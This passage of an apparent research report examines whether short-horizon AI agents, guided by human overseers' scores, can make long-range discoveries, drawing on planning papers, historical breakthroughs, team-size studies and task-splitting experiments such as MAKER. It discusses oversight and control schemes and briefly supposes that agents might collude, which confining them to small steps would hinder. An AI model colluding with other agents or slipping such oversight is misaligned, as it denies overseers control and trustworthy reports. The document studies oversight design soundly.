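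A planner can avoid this mistake without working through every possible future. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) proposes planning a whole batch of experiments as if all the results would arrive together, running one of them, and then planning again. If the batch covered all four months and kept the steps in order, such a planner would begin with the instrument. The planner still has to look far enough ahead to include the instrument's use.

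### How large the loss can be

*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, August 2026) generalised this problem. It treats discovery as a search for the lowest-cost route to a confident answer. Some actions measure something, and others only build a capability, such as a microscope, a calibrated assay or a simulator. The paper considers planners that rank actions by their cost and the information obtainable within a fixed number of steps, d. If the decisive measurement requires d + 1 builds, the first build has a cost but yields no information within d steps. Any measurement that yields a little information ranks higher, so the planner never starts to build.

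Suppose the available test gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question only 51% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence with it takes more than 5,000 readings on average. If each reading uses 1 unit of resources, and three builds at 3 units each would make an exact measurement possible for 1 more, the whole job could be done with 10. A planner that looks two steps ahead will take the 5,000 readings instead. The waste grows as the test gets weaker, and Hassoon and Dredze prove that it has no limit. Looking far enough ahead solves any particular problem, but for every fixed horizon there is another problem that requires looking further. Looking further also takes more computation. In a small test with 11 possible actions, a full search examined 135 possibilities when looking two steps ahead and 18,661 when looking four.

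Hassoon and Dredze ran the comparison on simulated circuits. The question was about a component that a planner could measure directly only after building two tools, each of which used 3 units of a 30-unit budget. The greedy rule built neither tool and failed in all 100 simulated worlds. Their own planner built both and answered correctly in all 100, using an average of 9.2 units. When the component left clear traces on the outside of the circuit, the greedy rule succeeded every time without any tools.

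Having the planner occasionally act at random worked poorly. In a setting where outside measurements were nearly useless, a planner that acted at random a tenth of the time failed in all ten runs, even with a budget of 300. When Hassoon and Dredze added 64 useless tools to the list of things it could build, it built 24 tools on average, most of them useless.

These are constructed problems, and Hassoon and Dredze do not claim that real research often contains long chains of prerequisites. To find out, they suggest checking whether a step-by-step planner could have reached past discoveries using the evidence of the time. Their planner also receives a complete list of the tools each measurement requires, while a real laboratory may have to discover these requirements. Their proof also assumes that building a tool reveals nothing about the question. In practice, builders often learn something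 from a failed prototype, so even a short-sighted planner has some reason to build.

### Letting the overseer look ahead

Hassoon and Dredze's successful planner also chooses one step at a time. It scores each action by adding the action's cost to an estimate of the remaining cost of reaching an answer, and takes the action with the lowest score. The estimate includes the cost of any tools still missing. When they set the estimate to zero, the planner failed in all 20 worlds where it needed tools. The planner's foresight comes from the score, as in the proposal for short-horizon AI, except that a person supplies the estimate.

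In the four-month example, an overseer could score each step by how likely the project would be to get an answer by the deadline after taking it. In the first month, she gives building 51%. She gives testing 33.5%, the chance of getting an answer by testing first and building afterwards (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30). An AI that looks only one month ahead and aims for the higher score now proposes building. In the second month, finishing the instrument again scores 51% and going back to the test scores 33.5%, so the AI finishes the instrument.

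She doesn't need to know these figures precisely. If the instrument has a chance p of answering the question in each month of use, building beats four months of testing when

1 − (1 − p)² > 1 − 0.95⁴

which simplifies to p > 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. She therefore needs to know only that the instrument will succeed more than about 10% of the time each month, when the true figure is 30%. Perhaps she also doubts that the instrument will work at all. If the team finds out as soon as it is finished, and can then go back to the old test for two months, building is the better choice as long as the chance that it works is above about 21%.

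She still has to score proposals well once the instrument exists. When Hassoon and Dredze's estimate covered only the missing tools, their planner built both, then spent the rest of its budget on cheap, uninformative tests and failed in all 20 worlds. Hassoon and Dredze also leave open whether a language model that scores proposals by its own judgement would value tools highly enough.

A carelessly chosen score can make a capable AI greedy. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one AI agent run about 100 experiments over ten weeks to improve an image-recognition network. The agent kept a change if it beat the best version so far and otherwise undid it. If a change helped only in combination with a second one, the agent would undo the first before it could try the second. A single early idea produced about 80% of the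 improvement on one standard set of images, and progress later stalled for dozens of experiments. It resumed after people widened what the agent could do, for example by giving it access to the research literature. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to the keep-or-undo rule, but they studied only one run, and people changed several things at once.

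Another remedy is to give the AI a long plan of its own. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a project whose instructions call for each agent to have a plan for 60 or more turns, with milestones and fallback experiments, instead of merely reacting to results. Its designers think in-depth research needs this kind of persistence. If the agent pursues the plan as its own goal, it is no longer a short-horizon AI. An overseer who kept the same plan and scored each turn against it could get much of the benefit, provided she understood the plan well enough to revise it.

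### Concepts that nobody has yet

In each of these examples, someone can say in advance what the instrument will measure and what would count as an answer. Hassoon and Dredze keep the set of possible hypotheses and questions fixed. They suggest that an action might also make a new kind of hypothesis possible, but they prove nothing about that case.

Suppose the laboratory's monthly test keeps failing because the substance it measures is a mixture of two, and nobody has thought to distinguish them. Separating the sample by an unusual method might give someone the idea. But the overseer cannot judge whether this step has more than a 10% chance of success, because success would mean answering a question nobody has asked.

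A longer planning horizon doesn't solve this, because a planner that looks ten years ahead still compares only outcomes it can describe, and it can't describe this one. It could prefer steps that expand what the laboratory can do, regardless of their eventual use. Hassoon and Dredze point out that a planner with this preference can value a useless tool as highly as the one that matters. An overseer who knows her field can do better. She may not be able to say what a sharper instrument would reveal, but if she thinks one in four such instruments proves as useful as the one in the example, building it is still better than four months of testing.

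The situation is different if the AI has thought of the two substances and the overseer hasn't. The AI can suggest spending an afternoon checking whether past measurements fall into two groups, and she can judge the result. The commenter who defended looking one step ahead thought the most important ability AI still lacked was forming theories about why things work, followed by choosing an experiment to decide between them. If so, the overseer mainly needs an AI with good ideas, and how far ahead it plans matters less.

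The overseer has the most to lose when an idea explains none of the old data and takes months to understand, as might be true of the physicist's ideas in Yudkowsky's objection to amplification. An AI with such an idea might be right to want to spend two years building an instrument, but the overseer would have no good reason to rate the first month of building above another round of the existing test.

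## How past breakthroughs were planned and divided

Hassoon and Dredze suggested checking whether someone who chose one step at a time could have made past discoveries. A few well-documented cases give a rough answer. For each, it helps to know who had the strategy in mind, for how long, and whether someone who did not know it could judge the separate pieces of work.

### Ricci flow and the Poincaré conjecture

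According to the Poincaré conjecture of 1904, the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without an edge in which every loop can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton's approach, which he published in 1982, was to let a space change shape by the equation

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

where g records the distances in the space and Ric(g) measures how it curves at each point. Under this "Ricci flow", curvature tends to even out, rather as heat does. A perfectly round three-dimensional sphere of radius r₀ keeps its shape while its radius shrinks according to r² = r₀² − 4t, and it vanishes at t = r₀²/4. Hamilton hoped that a lumpy space would become round before it vanished, which would prove that it had been a sphere all along.

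He showed in the same paper that this happens whenever the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere. That settled a special case of the conjecture, which any geometer could see was valuable even if the general case never followed. The programme was therefore not purely long-term by the test that Barak proposed to Kosoy. Other spaces form thin necks that pinch off too early. Hamilton proposed cutting the space at the neck, capping the ends and restarting the flow, and he kept publishing results on this approach through the 1990s. But he could not rule out one kind of singularity that cutting would not fix.

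Grigori Perelman ruled it out in November 2002, in the first of three papers he posted online after several years of publishing little. Specialists took about three years to work through them. Hamilton's half of the proof had come out in pieces that others could judge as they appeared. Perelman's half came nearly all at once, so someone supervising him in 1999 would have had little to judge his work by except his reputation.

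### Ten thousand pages

About a hundred mathematicians shared the work on a much longer proof, that of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. A finite group is a finite set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, much as primes do not factor into smaller whole numbers. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, in eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions.

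In the 1950s Richard Brauer proposed identifying a finite simple group from the elements that commute with an element of order two (an operation that undoes itself when repeated). Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite simple group outside the most basic family contains an element of order two. The classification of these groups depended on their 255-page proof, though specialists could also admire the result by itself. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step plan for the rest. Most steps had the form "every simple group with this property is on the known list", so people could prove and referee one case without working on the others. Michael Aschbacher's results then advanced the plan much faster than most specialists had expected.

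Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. The existing parts were mostly sound, and the mistake was in treating them as a complete proof.

Small error rates add up over a long proof, as mistakes do over a long task. If a proof needs 300 papers and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 5%. Mathematicians can usually repair a faulty lemma, so the figure is less alarming than it looks.

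### Seven years alone

A few separate contributions made Fermat's last theorem approachable. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution would produce a strange elliptic curve, a curve defined by a type of cubic equation. Jean-Pierre Serre made the suggestion precise, and in 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that such a curve would violate the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which links every elliptic curve to another kind of mathematical object. After that, proving enough of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem.

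Andrew Wiles worked for seven years, almost entirely in secret, on the modularity conjecture, which implies Fermat's Last Theorem. Most specialists thought the conjecture was out of reach, including John Coates, who had supervised his doctorate. An overseer who followed expert opinion in 1986 would have given the first month's work a low score, and probably the twelfth month's too. Yet Wiles progressed in stages. He later compared the work to exploring a dark mansion, in which he might stumble around one room for six months before finding the light switch.

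Early in 1993 Andrew Wiles explained his argument for Fermat's Last Theorem to a colleague, Nicholas Katz, who could follow it piece by piece. Later that year Katz's questions exposed a gap in one section, which Wiles repaired in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. Other people could therefore check each piece once Wiles had written it down, but nobody else could have judged well whether the next part of the problem was worth six months of work.

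### Many people on one proof

In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look together for an elementary proof of a known theorem about patterns in large grids. He asked them to post small ideas instead of going away to work at length, and wrote that ideally nobody would have to think very hard. Gowers and Michael Nielsen later counted about 800 substantial comments from 27 people in the 37 days it took to solve the core problem. Gowers had chosen the problem and sketched an approach, and a few very strong mathematicians did much of the work, but the group changed direction often and without a plan.

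This first Polymath project resembles the many shallow thoughts that Yudkowsky doubted could replace a deep one. Later projects had mixed results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, after years of work alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group cut the figure to 4,680, and anyone could track its progress by that one number. James Maynard, working separately, then found a better method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. Another project, on a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1, stalled after producing a useful reduction. Terence Tao completed the proof in 2015 by combining that reduction with a new result by two other mathematicians. In both cases the group did refining or preparatory work, but the decisive ideas came from individuals or pairs.

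Formalisation projects divide the work even more finely. Their members rewrite a proof in a language that a computer can check, starting from a "blueprint" that lists every lemma and the lemmas it depends on. In 2023 Tao and about two dozen others formalised a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in about three weeks. A volunteer could take one lemma, prove it and have the computer confirm it without knowing why the project needed it. These volunteers come closer than anyone else in this history to workers with a short horizon, but they were formalising a proof that had already been found.

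### How NASA chose its way to the Moon

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. By then NASA had flown one astronaut, for fifteen minutes. NASA kept to the goal for eight years, but for the first year it had not decided how to get to the Moon.

*Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), a NASA history, follows the choice between three ways of landing on the Moon. Direct ascent meant building an enormous new rocket, Nova, and landing the whole spacecraft on the Moon. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller rockets would launch parts that joined in orbit around the Earth, but the whole spacecraft would still land. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the ship for the journey home would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back.

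Under the third method, the fuel for the trip home and the heat shield for Earth's atmosphere stay in lunar orbit. Neither is needed on the Moon's surface, and landing them and lifting them off again would take more fuel. In 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, calculated in a two-page unpublished paper that leaving them in orbit could cut the mission's weight by half or more. His colleague John Houbolt became the idea's chief advocate. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, he argued that he would rather bring 7,000 pounds down to the surface than 150,000. A Russian theorist had described the essentials of the idea in 1916 and a British one in 1948, though the Langley engineers maintained that they did not know this.

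Getting lunar-orbit rendezvous judged properly took far longer than coming up with it. Astronauts could come down if a rendezvous failed near the Earth, but they would die if it failed in orbit around the Moon, 240,000 miles away. Engineers also suspected that a second cabin, with its own guidance and power, would use up the weight saved. When Houbolt presented his figures at headquarters in December 1960, a senior spacecraft designer told the room that the figures were false. A committee under George Low recommended direct ascent after one of its members reported that the lunar method was not worth considering. In June 1961 six members of another committee ranked the options, and none put lunar-orbit rendezvous first. One ranked it second, two third, two fourth and one fifth. The chairman of the next committee refused to let Houbolt discuss it, because the committee's instructions covered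 only the Earth-orbit method.

In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-in-command, though he feared he might lose his job for it. By then another committee had asked for all the methods to be compared on equal terms. Spacecraft engineers trying to design a landing for the large ship also found no good way to let the astronauts see the ground. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre had favoured the Earth-orbit method, endorsed the lunar-orbit method on 7 June 1962. NASA announced the choice on 11 July, although the president's science adviser still opposed it.

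The step was checkable, since NASA settled it with calculations and design studies long before anyone flew a rendezvous. But the overseers misjudged it for about a year and a half. An AI trained only to win approval for its current proposal would have had no reason to raise the idea again after the first few rejections, let alone to write the letter. An overseer can ask for a full analysis of each option before scoring any of them, as NASA eventually did.

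The choice also determined how well the work could be divided. A single craft that had to travel, land and re-enter the atmosphere would have required compromises in every part. Because the three modules had separate jobs, engineers could design each one nearly independently. An overseer who wants to assign work in small pieces may therefore first need a strategy that makes the work divisible.

Apollo also had an enabling step, which was rendezvous. In 1959 Houbolt urged NASA to fly a rendezvous experiment near the Earth, arguing that almost any advanced mission would need the technique, whether to a space station or to the Moon. The committee that heard him showed little interest. An overseer can accept that kind of argument before it has a plan. NASA practised rendezvous in the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966.

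Accounts differ on how much depended on Houbolt. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft group, thought NASA would have reached the same decision without him. Low thought it might not have, and that any other method would probably have failed. Hansen, whose book is about Houbolt, leans towards giving him the credit.

| Case | Who held the strategy | How long | Could others judge the pieces? |
|---|---|---|---|
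| Poincaré conjecture | Hamilton, then Perelman | About 20 years between them | Hamilton's as they appeared; Perelman's only at the end |
| Finite simple groups | Gorenstein, later with Aschbacher | About a decade from the 1972 plan | Yes, but Gorenstein counted an unfinished one as done |
| Fermat's last theorem | Wiles | Eight years, including the repair | Their correctness, yes; their promise, hardly |
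| First Polymath project | Gowers and a few others, loosely | Weeks | Yes, almost at once |
| Formalised proofs | Whoever wrote the blueprint | Weeks to years | Yes, by computer |
| Apollo | NASA's managers | Eight years | Yes, after months of analysis and several wrong verdicts |

In most of these examples, somebody held a strategy for far longer than a single step, and outsiders could usually tell whether a finished piece was sound. That is encouraging for the proposal to have people link an AI's short steps, but the comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Feit and Thompson chose their piece because they knew what it would open up, and a specialist who took on one case of the classification could notice that the case itself needed redefining. Except for the volunteers with their lemmas, everyone who did a short piece was also a long-range thinker. The examples show that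 the work could be divided, but not that workers with no view beyond their piece could have done it.

These cases are also famous successes. Nobody keeps a list of the mathematicians who spent seven years alone on a problem and found nothing, and committees get no credit for the strange ideas they were right to reject. One such idea, considered alongside Houbolt's, was to land fuel and spare parts on the Moon first, then send astronauts to assemble their return ship from them. One committee member ranked it first, though Houbolt thought it harebrained.

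### With a plan, with a programme, or with neither

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) thought that science as a whole needs no strategist. He compared scientists to helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces and work alone make no progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do better working in sight of one another, where each can see what the last piece has made possible and add the next. Scientists do the same by reading each other's results. Because nobody knows the final picture, they can advance only one step at a time, and they do best when the person most competent to choose each step chooses it.

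This supports short steps but counts against a single overseer. Polanyi argued that a central authority would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of the one person directing it, and critics of the short-horizon proposal point to the same limit. In his alternative, scientists form a network. Each understands only a tiny part of science but can judge the fields next to her own, and these overlapping neighbourhoods together cover all of science. Such a network could judge the steps AI proposes, instead of one person.

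The first Polymath project worked much like Polanyi's jigsaw. Apollo did not, but Polanyi's argument depends on the goal being unknown, and Kennedy had already named Apollo's. The analogy is weak because people can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, while a new instrument may not yet connect to any existing work. Polanyi trusted scientists to judge their colleagues' individual contributions, much as Barak and Edelman treat a scientific paper as something others can judge on its merits. He accepted that this would sometimes suppress original work, and thought the benefits outweighed the loss. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed on astonishing amounts of energy. Physicists could find no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe the result and ignored it, and they appear to have missed nothing by doing so.

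Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wrote mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, thought the unit that matters in science is the research programme, which lasts longer than any single contribution. Each programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when a test fails. A programme is healthy as long as these adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which are confirmed. Lakatos held that even a run of failed experiments is not sufficient reason to abandon a programme, and that people can often tell only in hindsight whether staying with it was wise.

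One of his examples is a real version of the laboratory whose test failed because it was measuring a mixture. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but chlorine came out at about 35.5 however carefully chemists purified it. A century later physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two forms, roughly three-quarters of weight 35 and one-quarter of weight 37, which average 35.5. An overseer who scored each purification by whether it brought the weight closer to a whole number would have given up on Prout's proposal. Further chemical purification would not have solved the problem either, because it could not separate the two forms. The answer came from research on radioactivity and on beams of charged atoms, which had other aims.

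The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman consider that pattern normal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards a great discovery rarely resemble it, so aiming at the discovery leads people away from those steps. Nobody developed vacuum tubes to build computers, for example. In an experiment they published in 2011, a program evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route to the exit ran into a dead end. The program solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it favoured robots that ended up nearer the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it ignored the exit and favoured robots that ended up somewhere new.

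If Stanley and Lehman are right, a long-range goal gives an AI little advantage in finding the greatest discoveries, which weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But an overseer would also do better to approve whatever looks interesting, with no project in mind, than to score each step by how much it will help her project. Searching for novelty alone can cover a maze because a maze is small, but a laboratory that did the same could go on building new but useless tools indefinitely. Stanley and Lehman rely on people's sense of what is interesting to prevent this. They also accept that aiming directly at a goal works when the goal is nearer. Apollo may be an example, because NASA could already see in 1961 which machines it had to build.

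### What small and large teams produce

Statistics on millions of projects avoid the bias towards famous successes. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each by what later work cites:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means that it has developed that work.

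Wu and colleagues found that papers became less disruptive with each added team member. The most disruptive 5% of papers included 8.6% of those with one author and 1.4% of those with ten. However, ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers. Most of the difference in disruption remained when the same people were compared in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. If dividing research among many people makes it less original, dividing it into short steps might too.

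Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later papers are to cite something on it, which lowers D regardless of what the paper achieved. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under their own measure, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Nobel-winning papers in their data had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

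In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, a reply that shares an author with the 2019 study, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) object that the new measure classes almost every paper as disruptive. If a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40, at most 40 later papers can cite both, so the score against that reference cannot fall below (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2. Most references have few citations, so their high scores dominate the average. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that D classes as developing earlier work, the new measure classes 106 as disruptive. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, and teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. This result supports the claim about large teams better than the claim about small ones, because the test looked only at the developmental end of the scale. The dispute is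 only weeks old, and the two groups also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists grow.

Team size is a poor measure of how long a project's steps are. A ten-author paper may follow one person's ten-year strategy, and a single author may write up an idea from one afternoon. The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans) includes a finding more relevant to short-horizon AI. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may propose what they expect reviewers to like, or that teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. The first two explanations would also apply to an AI that works for an overseer's approval. The data are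 not enough to separate these from the third, or from the possibility that agencies choose teams that already do less disruptive work.

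## Tests of splitting long tasks into short pieces

In nearly all the historical cases, the people who did a short piece of work also understood the project around it. To test work without that advantage, several researchers have split up long tasks, limited what each worker could see or how long each could work, and measured the results. The earliest tests used people because no AI of the time could do the work.

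### Ten minutes each

Christiano's amplification scheme works only if people can divide a hard question among reasoners who each see a small part of it. Ought called this idea factored cognition and had two tools for testing it by the end of 2018. Mosaic arranged a question as a tree in which each participant saw only one sub-question. Relay gave each person a strict time limit but otherwise let them work as they liked.

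*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 volunteer programmers used Relay between September and November 2018 to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need a short program. One problem asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a player who had never seen the problem took over. The chain ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

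The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes a problem, which would often have been enough for one person, though the players spread their time unevenly and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 people and lasted nearly seven hours. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which was still there when the last player took over because it was hard to find in a program that size in ten minutes.

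Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and practised players might have done much better. The players' accounts are more useful than the success rate. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest. Finding a bug, by contrast, often required understanding both the problem and the program. In at least one document, the players worked out for themselves that some turns should go entirely to tidying the notes.

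Ought did not continue the relay. A later experiment, which Evans announced on LessWrong, was closer to the overseer's job. Each participant judged one step of a short argument about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants could tell some invalid arguments from valid ones by spotting an implausible step. Later tests replaced the people with language models, which can take far more turns than volunteers would and let researchers measure how often a single step goes wrong.

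### How errors multiply

The arithmetic that Barak and Edelman applied to dead ends in training holds for any long task. An error rate of 1% a step leaves a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and a 0.004% chance of finishing 1,000. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

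H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the feasible task length H is about 69 steps when the accuracy per step p is 99%, 693 steps when p is 99.9%, and 6,931 when p is 99.99%. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that the rapid growth of METR's time horizon is compatible with slowing gains in accuracy per step.

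The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required only execution, with no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

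All but the smallest models got the first turn right every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had kept a correct total in fewer than half the runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% a turn would produce that result, but these models made no errors on the first turn, so their accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Very large models answered the hundredth turn almost perfectly when all the earlier answers were correct, and did worse the more of them were wrong. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

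This suggests starting each short step in a chain with a fresh copy of the model that is given the current state of the work but not the earlier mistakes.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading language models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

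Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the present position and the last move. The model returns the next move and the position it leads to, and MAKER passes that position to the next call. To catch mistakes, MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

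1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to a model that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps.

| Steps | One attempt per step | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on a given step about 99 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that answered wrongly less than 1% of the time. With a required lead of three votes, their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

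Voting keeps costs this low only if the pieces are small. An agent that takes 1,000 moves at a time has to get all of them right to cast a correct vote. At a 1% error rate, that would make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive as taking one move at a time. Errors in the votes also have to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, and that badly formatted answers often came from muddled reasoning. MAKER therefore threw out long and malformed answers instead of repairing them. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

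Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they chose it to measure reliability. For this report's question, it matters more that the prompt gave the agents the strategy. After 524,287 moves, all nineteen smaller disks are on the spare peg and none is on its final peg. A player that judged each move by how many disks had reached the right peg would never reach that position. MAKER's agents didn't have to understand why these moves help, because the prompt told them which rule to follow. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight from executing it and say that they tested only execution. They also suggest that confining each agent to one small step would make AI easier to audit and give agents less chance to collude.

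### One step at a time or a whole plan

MAKER's agents never planned, so the puzzle doesn't show what an agent loses by planning only one step ahead. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of planning directly on about 3,000 questions that an agent can answer by searching databases or Wikipedia. One question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to find Instagram's parent company, look up both headcounts and compare them, which takes four tool calls.

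The single-step agent chose one tool call, read the result and chose the next. The full-plan agent wrote out all the calls in advance, ran them, and made a new plan only if a call failed. Otani and colleagues gave both agents the same tools and ran them with four language models, three times in each set-up. The two agents were about equally accurate on long and short chains of calls, on questions with several branches, and when the researchers made the tools less forgiving of badly worded requests. But the full-plan agent used a third to a half as many tokens, because it didn't have to reread everything after each call.

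On this evidence, an AI limited to planning one step at a time uses more computing time but is no less accurate. Otani and colleagues restrict this result to well-defined tasks in stable surroundings, and they expect planning one step at a time to do better in exploratory work, where each result changes what is worth trying. Their single-step agent could see the whole question throughout and was trying to answer it, so the comparison doesn't cover an AI that aims only to finish the current step well.

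### When several agents help

Dividing a task among several agents raises another difficulty, because each agent has to learn what the others have found. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents discussing among themselves, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total number of working rounds as the single agent, so a team could not win simply by doing more work.

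Compared with a single agent, teams' results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%, with an average loss of 0.3% over all teams and tasks. The largest gain came in financial analysis, where a team under a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could read the news and regulations while another read a company's official filings and a third looked at its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The largest loss came in Plancraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, where all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time.

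Plancraft and the Towers of Hanoi both consist of steps that must be done in order, yet splitting the work failed in Plancraft and succeeded in the Towers of Hanoi, probably because it was split differently. MAKER gave each agent the exact position after the previous move, so no information was lost, and it ran at least three attempts at each step. Kim and colleagues' agents took on roles, summarised their findings for one another, and had to fit the conversation into the same allowance as a single agent. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studies teams of agents that build websites, earlier researchers blamed the limits of larger teams on redundant output, lack of variety and coordination overhead.

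Kim and colleagues also found that a team tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Their models were no more capable than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. If the threshold holds for stronger models, splitting a task among agents will help less often as models improve, and people who split tasks for safety will more often lose performance.

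Having a coordinator check the work also seemed to matter. Based on records of the agents' work, errors grew an estimated 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures probably overstate the problem. The share of tasks that failed grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, and error growth did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the team.

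### A compiler from two weeks of short sessions

These experiments all used tasks that researchers had prepared for testing. In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a much larger piece of engineering. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

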